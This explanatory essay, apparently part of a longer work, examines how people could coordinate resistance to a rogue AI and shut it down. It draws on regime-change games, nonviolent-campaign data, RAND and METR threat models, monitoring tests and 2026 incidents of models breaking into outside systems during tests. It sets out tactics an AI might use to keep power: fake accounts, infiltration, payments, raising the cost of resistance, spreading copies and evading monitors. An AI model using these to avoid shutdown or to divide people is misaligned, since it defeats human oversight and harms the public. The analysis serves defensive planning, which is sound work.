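People who are waiting for others to act need to see what the others are doing, but under a dangerous ruler people hide what they think. Kuran argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of lying about what they believe. While the opposition looks weak, most people lie, so nearly everyone can seem to support a government they hate.

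In one of Kuran's examples, the public backs the government unanimously, and would return to unanimity if people expected less than 20% to side with the opposition. If they expected more than 20%, the most discontented would switch sides, their example would bring over the less discontented, and soon the government would have no support. The percentages are weighted by influence, so an army lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a farmer in a remote village. Against an AI, a power station engineer might count for more than either.

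Kuran's main case is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. Discontent alone had not been enough to start a revolution, and the revolution surprised the people who had worked for it.

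This gives a resistance some hope, because public obedience to an AI would not prove that people had accepted it. But the AI might know more about hidden opposition than the Shah did. If it could read private messages, it could estimate how many people secretly opposed it, while each of them still thought they were in a small minority. It could also create thousands of fake accounts that supported it. If people believed these belonged to real neighbours, they would expect less opposition and keep quiet, even though nobody had changed their mind about the AI.

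### How dangerous does acting have to be?

Economists use a *regime-change game* to study how people decide whether to act when they are unsure how strong the ruler is and what others will do. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used this kind of game to explain currency crises, in which a central bank stops defending its currency if enough speculators sell it. The version below comes from *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007).

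Each person chooses whether to attack the regime. The regime falls if the share of people who attack is at least $\theta$, the regime's strength. Someone who attacks loses $c$, which is between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the regime falls. Attacking is therefore worth $1-c$ if it succeeds and $-c$ if it fails, and staying home is worth 0. So people attack only if they think the chance of success is at least $c$.

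If everyone knew $\theta$ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, there would be two stable outcomes. Either everyone would attack and win, or nobody would attack because nobody expected anyone else to. The game is more informative when each person has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of $\theta$.

Consider someone whose estimate leaves them exactly undecided. When private estimates are very precise, this person has no idea whether most other people have seen more encouraging estimates or less encouraging ones. For all they know, the share attacking could equally well be 10%, 50% or 90%. If the strongest regime that can fall has strength $\hat\theta$, the chance that enough people attack is $1-\hat\theta$. The person is undecided only if this chance equals the cost, so

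$$1-\hat\theta = c, \quad \text{or} \quad \hat\theta = 1-c.$$

| Cost of attacking, $c$ | How sure people must be of success | Regimes that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | $\theta$ below 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $\theta$ below 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 70% | $\theta$ below 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 90% | $\theta$ below 0.1 |

Suppose a regime would fall if 40% of people attacked it. If the harm to each attacker is 0.3, almost everyone attacks and the regime falls. If the harm is 0.9, almost nobody attacks, even though the regime is no stronger and attackers would still gain if enough others joined. An AI could therefore protect itself by making resistance more dangerous, without building new defences. Resistance is already dangerous under human rulers. According to Peace Science Digest, governments used lethal violence against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006.

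But if $\theta$ rises above 1, the regime would survive even if everyone attacked, so anyone who knew this would stay at home, however brave they were or however little they stood to lose. Automated force could raise $\theta$ above 1 for demonstrations, because a bigger crowd would make no difference if machines could clear any crowd from the streets. However, $\theta$ depends on the kind of counter-action. An AI whose robots could disperse any march might still collapse if a tenth of its power workers stopped work, and people who assumed it could also withstand strikes would give up too early.

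One optimistic feature of the game is that only people who take part gain. Removing a rogue AI would benefit everyone, including those who took no part, so a selfish person might leave the danger to others. Kuran assumes that people ignore their own tiny effect on the outcome and respond to rewards such as comradeship, a good reputation and not having to lie. Hatred of the AI would not be enough, so a resistance would have to offer its members such rewards.

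### Why a failed attempt makes the next one harder

If a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it was strong enough to do so. In the model by Angeletos and colleagues, this makes people less willing to try again, and a larger failed attack discourages them more. Another attack becomes possible only after they have gathered enough new information about the regime's strength. Long quiet periods can alternate with periods when an attack might suddenly happen, even if the regime has not changed.

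A resistance to AI would have to choose when to strike. If people struck before they were ready and lost, they might need months or years to regain their confidence. If they waited, an AI that was building robots could push $\theta$ above 1 in the meantime. The basic model leaves out this risk of waiting because it keeps $\theta$ fixed. In an extension that lets $\theta$ change, a bad enough shock to the regime can make an attack inevitable. For an AI, such a shock might be a publicly visible software fault that disabled its robots.

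Rulers also have reason to manipulate what people believe about $\theta$. In Chris Edmond's version of the game, a dictator distorts the private information people receive. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) studies how a regime's defender could design information to make coordination collapse. However, Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, question whether secretly distorting information improves a regime's chances. People who expect a ruler to exaggerate its strength can discount what they hear. This would be harder with an AI, because people would have little experience of how much it exaggerated, and a video of a robot army could look the same whether or not the army existed.

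### What the record of mass movements shows

Mass movements have often won with far fewer people than these examples might suggest. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared more than 100 nonviolent campaigns of the twentieth century with more than 200 violent ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Erica Chenoweth*, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but only 26% of the violent ones did.

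*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers a larger set of campaigns to remove a national leader or win independence. Of the 565 that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, meaning they reached their goal within a year of their peak. Another 16% of the nonviolent campaigns and 12% of the violent ones partly succeeded.

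Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns have a large advantage over violent ones, even after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. These controls matter because people might choose nonviolence more often against weaker governments. Chenoweth's favoured explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and a wider range of people, including some with friends or relatives on the other side.

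The best-known finding from this research is the *3.5% rule*. In the original data, every campaign with active participation from at least 3.5% of the population succeeded, as did many smaller ones. If that were enough to defeat an AI, a resistance would need only a small minority, such as 1.75 million people in a country of 50 million.

The 3.5% rule describes past campaigns and is not a law. Alexei Anisin, cited in the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, argues that the data omit some failed nonviolent uprisings and some successful violent revolutions, which would bias the comparison in favor of nonviolence. He also argues that the researchers overlooked unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, which helped some of the revolutions succeed. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded and corrected the data, and Chenoweth published "cautionary updates" to the rule in 2020.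 People may also join a campaign in large numbers because it already looks likely to win, so high participation may not be what causes success.

Campaigns now succeed much less often than they used to. From 2010 to 2019, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns also shrank, from an average of 2.7% of the population at their peak in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. It probably counts a different set of movements, so its lower success rate isn't evidence of a further decline.

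In 2020, Chenoweth attributed the decline mainly to changes in the movements, which had become smaller and relied too heavily on demonstrations, neglecting general strikes and other action that does more to disrupt a government. By April 2025, Chenoweth was putting more emphasis on governments. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), Chenoweth argues that a weakness of peaceful protest can't explain the trend, because armed campaigns are also failing more often, and that rulers have become better at defeating every kind of opponent. This explanation is more worrying for resistance to AI, since an AI could copy the methods that work for rulers.

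Every regime in these data also depended on people to enforce its orders. When 3.5% of the population could bring down a government, it was usually because police officers, soldiers and officials stopped obeying it. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about whether resistance would work against an AI that doesn't need people to enforce its orders.

### When the police stop obeying

In October 2000, crowds gathered in Belgrade after Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, tried to steal an election. Commanders ordered the police to fire on them, but as Chenoweth tells it, the police pretended not to hear. Activists with stolen walkie-talkies heard the order, saw that nobody obeyed it and realised they had won.

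*Enforcer defection* is the refusal of soldiers, police or officials to carry out a ruler's orders. It can allow a small movement to succeed, because the movement doesn't have to defeat an army that won't fight. Defection can also start with civilians. In South Africa, many white business owners began to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. During Sudan's revolution in 2019, professional associations stopped cooperating with the government.

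Soldiers also have thresholds for refusing orders, because one who refuses alone may face execution, while a whole regiment that refuses is fairly safe. Rulers therefore try to stop refusals from spreading. Chenoweth describes how they teach recruits that protesters are foreign agents, buy the loyalty of senior officers, purge or jail suspected doubters, and divide their forces so that one part can defect without the rest. They also assign some of the violence to men in plain clothes who can't be linked to a particular force.

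Machines could achieve all of this more easily. Armed robots wouldn't hold back for fear of hurting relatives in the crowd, as police might. Even before robots replaced any police, software could record which officers had received an order and what each did next, so officers could no longer pretend not to have heard it.

Automation would not have to be complete to make defection useless. Suppose a ruler stays in power as long as 60% of the usual enforcement work gets done. If people do all the work, the ruler falls once more than 40% of them refuse. If machines do a share $a$ of it, the proportion of people who would have to refuse rises to

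$$\frac{0.4}{1-a}.$$

Suppose a ruler falls when 40% of enforcement work stops. If machines did 30% of the work, about 57% of the human enforcers would have to refuse orders to bring the ruler down. If machines did half, 80% would have to refuse. If machines did more than 60%, the ruler could survive even if every human enforcer refused. These numbers are invented, and in reality some tasks matter more than others. But people might lose the protection that comes from enforcers' ability to refuse while many police were still human.

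Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many others to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could replace them. A head of state might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to nobody else. Or the people who built a military AI might secretly make it loyal to themselves, and this loyalty would pass inspection and become apparent only after the army had come to rely on the system.

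In a coup of this kind, the AI could be doing what its owner wanted. A few people would still be in control, but everyone else would face the same difficulty as if the AI had acted for itself, because no appeal to conscience would stop the machines. The coup could also lead to a wider loss of control, because a ruler who had dismissed the army would have nobody left to call on if the AI stopped obeying.

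Officials matter as much as soldiers. A tax office can lose files, a judge can release prisoners, and a clerk can delay a payment until the ruler gives up. AI doesn't need robots to do office work, so it could take over officials' role in enforcement long before it could police a street.

Engineers could try to train military and government AI to reject unlawful orders. That might work against a human planning a coup, but it would be much less dependable against a rogue AI that could retrain or replace the systems. A ruler could do the same if nobody else controlled the software. Machines also have weaknesses that soldiers don't. They need charging, repairs and software updates, and the people who provide these could still refuse. A single flaw in shared software might disable a whole force within hours, faster than a mutiny could spread.

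### Dividing the human side

An AI with too few machines to overpower people could try to keep them from uniting. According to Chenoweth, rulers already encourage hostility between ethnic or political groups and send agents into movements to provoke violence, which drives away more cautious supporters. They also punish selectively, since the rest of the public may see no reason to get involved if only a few activists are jailed on charges of terrorism or treason. In Myanmar, the regime blocked the internet to stop people organising, restored it long enough for news of an atrocity to spread, and then blocked it again before people could plan a response.

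An AI could infiltrate a movement on a much larger scale than human agents could by posing as thousands of members at once, all of them agreeable until it was time to start an argument. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports that activists, researchers and technologists at a Harvard workshop thought authoritarian governments were already using AI for surveillance and disinformation. Their testimony is informed, but it doesn't measure how much AI adds to older methods. Chenoweth, whose expertise is in social movements, also admits to knowing very little about AI.

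Payment may be simpler than persuasion. In the regime-change game, suppose the AI gives people a payment $b$, in advance, for staying at home. They now attack only if the chance of success is at least $c+b$, so regimes fall only if

$$\theta < 1-c-b.$$

If the cost of attacking is 0.3 and the AI pays nothing, regimes weaker than 0.7 fall. If it pays people 0.4 not to attack, only regimes weaker than 0.3 fall, the same protection as raising the cost of attacking to 0.7. Payments also create less anger than punishments. Paying everyone would be expensive, but as the AI needed fewer workers, it could pay only the few whose refusal would still hurt it.

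Some people would side with the AI without a bribe. Business owners might have grown rich from it, and citizens of a badly run country might prefer it to their own government. A country at war might fear its human enemy more than the AI. In Kuran's account, people who sincerely supported the Shah stayed loyal longest, some at great risk even after he fell. Sincere allies could help an AI by representing it in public, arguing its case and reporting on their neighbours. Allies who joined for money or safety would be less dependable, and might leave together once the AI looked likely to lose.

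The AI could also offer different terms to different groups, for example by promising to leave one country alone if that country stayed out of the AI's war with another. Each country might do better by accepting, even if they could have won together. To resist such offers, people would have to believe that the AI would break its promises once it no longer needed their cooperation.

### What could help people coordinate?

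A conditional pledge addresses the gap in Granovetter's crowd. Suppose all 100 people secretly tell a trusted counter how many others would have to join before they would act. The counter would see that nobody is willing to go second but everybody is willing to act if the other 99 do, and could then tell them all to act at once. Workers could also promise to strike only if a million others made the same promise. The weak point is the counter, since an AI that controlled it could report too few pledges or use them to identify people to arrest.

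Anonymous methods expose participants less. Kuran suggests that a revolt can begin when people discover how widely others have been hiding their views. A secret ballot could reveal this, and so could everyone turning off their lights at nine o'clock. Such a display requires little of each person, and because it happens in the physical world, an AI would find it harder to fake than a million online posts.

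People can also make collective action safer and easier to sustain. Chenoweth points out that staying at home for three days can shut down an economy without giving soldiers a crowd to shoot at. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do. A strike fund would help people hold out longer. These tactics work only while the AI still needs human workers or customers.

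Friendship can help people act together, although it doesn't always. In Granovetter's example, someone will join a riot once half of a crowd of 100 has. If 48 people have joined, this person stays out. But if 20 of the people in the crowd are friends, 15 of whom have joined, and the person counts each friend twice, the share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Friends who hold back have the opposite effect. In Granovetter's simulations, adding friendships to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 most often cut the riot from 100 people to one.

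Participants in Chenoweth and colleagues' workshop agreed that AI cannot replace personal relationships in a movement, and some feared that relying on it would weaken them. Most still thought that movements would fall further behind if they refused to use it. AI could help a movement work out which officials or businesses a ruler depends on, or spot signs of infiltrators. In Russia's 2018 municipal elections, a group wrote software to search polling station video for unusual movements around the ballot boxes, and found hundreds of instances of people stuffing in pre-marked ballots. Similar tools might help a resistance show that an AI's supporters were fake.

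The workshop's participants also wanted movements to own or control their AI tools as far as possible, and to design them on the assumption that an opponent is watching. Against a rogue AI, that would mean running older or simpler models on computers with no outside connection. Those models would give worse advice than the best commercial ones, but a movement that used a commercial model to plan a strike might reveal its timing to the rogue AI.

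## Could an AI that had spread across the world be shut down?

Even if enough people and their governments agreed to act, they would still need a way to stop the AI. If it ran in a few known data centres, they could cut the power, seize the buildings and wipe the machines, but if it had copies on computers in a hundred countries, they would first have to find them. Any measure that reached every copy at once would also disrupt the computers that hospitals, banks and armies use.

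Vermeer's (2025) paper for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, covers three ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world or soon will: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose them because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to use them alone and at short notice. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his mostly pessimistic conclusions don't apply to an AI in a few known places. He also assumed a very dangerous AI that could survive without human maintainers, which today's AI systems can't do.

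### Confined or dispersed

Gruetzemacher sorts rogue AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in the world's systems. A weak AI with little access is a nuisance, but weak AIs can be hard to remove if they keep copying themselves across cloud servers and household devices. A very capable AI that has just escaped is an emergency, though for a short time it depends on computers that people can identify. The worst case is a capable AI that is deeply embedded, perhaps has money or property, and has prepared for attempts to stop it. A very capable AI confined to one building might therefore be easier to stop than a less capable one with copies in many places, as long as people acted before it got out.

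Vermeer cites METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) for the scenario of an AI that copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined how close real systems were to this and concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running through a determined shutdown.

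METR also expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months. METR (November 2026) later found that the relevant abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure, so the earlier finding may already be out of date. The participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could also withhold information or quietly withdraw. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power (*Progress Report*, 2026).

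A company can switch off its own machines, but it first has to notice that something is wrong. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time, so its average success rate was between 23% and 47%. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI also disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Companies can often read an AI's equivalent of those notes, because the most advanced models METR tested worked through hard tasks in ordinary language.

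### What people could cut off

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. They are listed roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do, from least to most. An AI could survive in one region with only some of the five, so people could end its worldwide operation and still have local survivors to deal with. The claim that an AI needs all five seems too strong if the AI still has human workers, since they can do the robots' jobs.

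The framework has three classes of response. Against a rogue AI, they look like this:

| Class | How far the disruption reaches | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Important parts of the infrastructure | Closing cloud regions, dividing or cutting networks, disabling robots |
| 2 | Essential services across wide areas | Emergency shutdown of power and production |

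Responders might have to jump from a very small response to a very large one. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can find and control, so they would have to check this first. A Class 2 response would need extremely strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. Gruetzemacher admits such evidence might not arrive quickly, and so suggests keeping Class 2 as a last resort.

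### Nuclear explosions high above the ground

A nuclear explosion at high altitude sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. Vermeer considers using the first, fastest part of the pulse to destroy the electronics that a rogue AI runs on. A later, slower part can do catastrophic damage to the power grid.

Near the ground, the field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. An antenna one centimetre long would then pick up

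$$50{,}000\ \text{V/m} \times 0.01\ \text{m} = 500\ \text{V},$$

which could permanently damage small components connected to it.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the field to a tenth and would reduce the 500 V to 50 V. Concrete and masonry provide less, but still enough to matter, and many devices have some built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. He doubts that anyone could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

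An attack would also take many weapons. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb doesn't produce a much stronger field, and a higher explosion spreads a weaker pulse over more ground. An explosion below 100 km could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 of them, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about

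$$\frac{0.10 \times 150{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}^2}{100{,}000\ \text{km}^2} = 150.$$

The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. The gaps would give both the AI and other governments time to react.

An electromagnetic pulse might well do more harm to people than to the AI. Long cables pick up more of its energy than short ones, so the power grid is more exposed than a server behind thick walls. A blackout would harm the AI too, but if it had backups or shielded robots, people would have destroyed the power, computers and telephones they needed to fight it, along with much of what kept them alive.

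Other countries might also retaliate. American warheads exploding over their territory would look like the start of a nuclear war, and Vermeer warns that even US partners might respond in kind. The United States could try to explain its plan in advance, but it would have to convince every nuclear power quickly.

The attack would make sense only if the pulse did enough damage, there were enough suitable weapons, the AI was harmed more than humanity's ability to resist, and no nuclear power could retaliate massively. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would be met, especially if the attack had to work worldwide. Attacking a few known sites would be more practical, but people could simply cut the power to those sites instead.

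### Switching off the internet

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and its existing copies from working together. The internet has few central points of failure, because its designers built it to keep working when parts break. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down, which people could combine.

The first option is to shut down the internet through the system that directs its traffic. The internet's roughly 200,000 separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest companies, called Tier 1 providers, all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would probably detect the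 change and start to reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also find other routes through smaller networks.

The American government would have a better chance of controlling the providers on its own territory. Vermeer thinks controlling them might be enough to isolate the United States from the rest of the internet. Isolation would not stop an AI that already had copies inside and outside the United States, but it could protect a country that the AI had barely reached.

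The second way is to target the domain name system, which turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Since those three countries are American allies, Vermeer thinks this might be the most manageable option. However, the servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store the information they provide. Most name lookups would probably keep working for about a day, then fail as the stored records expired.

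The larger problem is that computers don't need domain names to communicate. Vermeer calls the domain name system "a solution to a human problem", so losing it might hinder people trying to read the news more than it would hinder a clever AI.

The third way is to disconnect the cables. Networks meet in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99% of the data that travels between continents. There are over 1,000 active exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned cables, but traffic is concentrated in relatively few of them. According to one estimate, 50 to 70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in one county in Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, along with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic.

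Even then, satellites, cables within countries and the private networks of large companies would keep some data moving. Cutting everything off would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available.

An incomplete shutdown of the internet could still help. Suppose a copy of the AI takes up a terabyte. At one gigabit per second, sending it takes a little over two hours, but at ten megabits per second, it takes more than nine days. A short instruction from one copy to another would arrive almost immediately at either speed. So a badly damaged internet might slow the AI's spread considerably without doing much to stop its existing copies from coordinating.

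People would also need to organise without the internet. Payments, emergency services, traffic control, armies and the equipment that runs power stations and factories all depend on it to some extent. Every copy of the AI would still exist, and people would have to find and delete them with far worse communications than before.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer considers AI tools the most promising of the three options, but also highly speculative. He describes two kinds. *Digital vermin*, programs that spread from computer to computer, would use up processing power and leave less for the rogue AI. A *hunter/killer AI* would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

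Both would need to be very good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks this is a reasonable assumption, because a world that had produced a rogue AI with such skills could presumably build other systems with the same skills. Digital vermin would also have to change themselves to run on new computers and to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them, and the rogue AI might remove them faster than they could adapt. Ideally, they would have a switch that let people turn them off after the crisis. But the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first, so people might have to decide whether being able to turn the vermin off is worth that risk.

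The hunter/killer AI poses a harder version of this problem. To beat an opponent with no restrictions, it might need nearly as much freedom to act, and people might then lose control of it as well. Carlsmith's doubts about whether narrow tools could match a rogue AI that makes long-term plans also apply here. However, a hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI might have to steal small amounts of computing power from machines whose owners were trying to remove it. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter/killer AI.

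These tools would probably damage infrastructure much less than the other two options. But digital vermin would slow down every computer they occupied, including ones in hospitals, and a hunter/killer AI that mistook ordinary software for its target could break the systems people were trying to save.

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher would use the AI tools at different times. Vermeer suggests that people might release them first, then shut down the internet to stop what remained of the rogue AI from spreading, and keep the nuclear option as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would normally cut off infrastructure first, because the tools can't immediately deprive a rogue AI of power or network connections, and then use the tools to remove it.

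A hunter/killer AI that travels over the internet can't reach its targets once the internet is off, but while the internet is on, the rogue AI can travel too. People might get round this by dividing the network into sections, installing the hunter/killer AI in each one separately, and reconnecting a section only after clearing it. That would be slow, and someone would have to carry the software to each section, but it wouldn't depend on the hunter/killer AI moving faster than the rogue AI across the whole world.

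### Why restoring services too early could undo success

People who had contained an AI might find its copies idle and assume they had won. If they then restored power and networks with copies still in place, they would be roughly back where they started. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to finish neutralising the AI before they lift any restrictions.

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how thorough neutralisation might have to be. Suppose an AI had a million copies before containment, and that the number doubles every week when nothing stops it. If people leave $n$ copies when they restore services, the AI is back to a million after

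$$t = \log_2\!\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{n}\right)\ \text{weeks}.$$

Deleting 99.9% of the copies would leave 1,000 and gain people about ten weeks. Deleting 99.99% would leave 100 and gain them a little over 13 weeks. Each tenfold reduction in the number of surviving copies gains only about 3.3 more weeks, unless people find the last copy.

It would be very hard for inspectors to know whether they had found every copy of the AI. Suppose there are 20 billion connected devices, and inspectors check a million of them at random without finding a copy. Even if they never miss one, they can be only 95% confident that fewer than about 3 devices per million are infected, which could still mean nearly 60,000 devices. Checking the most likely hiding places would work better than checking at random, if the inspectors guessed those places correctly.

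But people might not need to find every copy of a weak AI. During the shutdown, they could repair the security flaws that had let it spread. If each remaining copy then made fewer than one new copy, on average, before someone deleted it, the number of copies would shrink even with the internet on, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. Relying on this would be dangerous against a capable AI, which might stay quiet while people measured its spread and later find new flaws to exploit.

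The order in which services return matters too. Gruetzemacher suggests that if people had stopped the AI by cutting the power, they might disconnect the networks before restoring it, so that any copies that restarted couldn't reach one another. Computers could start in a safe mode while people tested them. Replacing all the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's existence.

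### What a shutdown would do to people

Gruetzemacher argues that supply chains could collapse if digital systems failed for several days across a country or the world. Shops, warehouses and shipping companies would struggle to know what to send where, and medicines might run out. A widespread power cut would be worse, because it could stop water supplies and medical equipment. Losing natural gas in winter would be particularly dangerous in cold countries. Modern supply chains depend so heavily on global networks that there is no close historical precedent, and Gruetzemacher doesn't estimate how many people would die.

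Searching billions of devices for the AI could take months, and the harm from cutting off power and phones would grow each day. The public would have strong reasons to demand them back long before anyone could promise that the AI was gone.

Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of response only when an incident does about as much damage as the response would. This would prevent governments from cutting off a continent's power to stop a minor computer virus. But a rogue AI might do little damage until it was too strong to stop, so governments would also have to consider what it was likely to do next and whether a shutdown would work.

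Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the AI will cause a catastrophe with harm $D$ if people leave it alone, and a probability $q$ that a shutdown would prevent that catastrophe. If the shutdown itself does harm $C$, it is worthwhile on average only if

$$pqD > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{qD}.$$

To use invented figures, if an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people and a shutdown would kill 10 million, a shutdown with a 20% chance of working would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 5%. With a 2% chance of working, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 50%, and with less than a 1% chance, a shutdown would not be worthwhile even if catastrophe were certain. The doubts about whether nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown would stop an AI therefore matter as much as the harm these measures would do.

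Officials would have to make this judgement quickly and with poor information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Preparation would make a shutdown easier to justify. If stockpiled food and medicine, along with backup power for essential services, cut the deaths from a shutdown from 10 million to one million, a shutdown with a 2% chance of working would be worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe reached 5%, rather than 50%. Gruetzemacher adds that preparation might deter an AI from trying to take control. A threat to cut off its electricity is more believable from a government that can keep its people fed and warm during the blackout.

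## Would governments recognise the problem and act in time?

Before a government could order a shutdown, officials would have to work out that an AI was causing the problem, agree on a response, and find someone with the power and equipment to carry it out. No government has yet had to do this while an AI was resisting. The closest evidence comes from exercises with current and former officials, and from incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests.

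### The Robot Insurgency exercises

In spring 2025, RAND began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency, completing four runs with different players in two months. In each run, Smith and colleagues had 11 to 14 people play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

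Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, an unknown attacker had taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks worldwide. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody knew.

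The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government would struggle to mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first few days might rule out the right response later. An AI could exploit this by planting false evidence against China.

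Players suggested some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack: strengthening the defences of military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could shut down the riskiest machines and leave the rest running. They didn't know which systems were in use or which were most vulnerable, and they would need help from the companies that made and ran the machines, including some companies abroad. Some players wanted physical switches built into the machines, since a software command might not stop a compromised robot. One group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials might have no trustworthy way to contact the companies. Players in two groups discussed what to tell the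 public, and disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves, which might save lives but might also destroy equipment needed for the response.

Two hours of role play can show what experienced people ask for first and where their plans conflict. Every group had doubts about targeted shutdowns, including the one made up only of current and former officials, so the doubts probably reflect a real weakness. But the exercise can't show how quickly real agencies would identify a rogue AI, because the players were told the answer after a week in the scenario. It also can't show whether the players' responses would have worked, because nobody carried them out and the script had the agents spread worldwide whatever the players recommended in the first turn. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that conclusion partly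 reflects the scenario RAND wrote.

### How long it took to notice real incidents

Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside systems during tests of their hacking skills that involved the same contractor, Irregular. A model had to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of information, but the test machines had unintended internet access, and some of the made-up companies shared a name with a real one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular traced Google's case to the same security problems as the others, so the incidents are less independent than they look.

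Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI models had carried out a break-in. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It could initially reach only two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

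That search missed some records. In August, while collecting material for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

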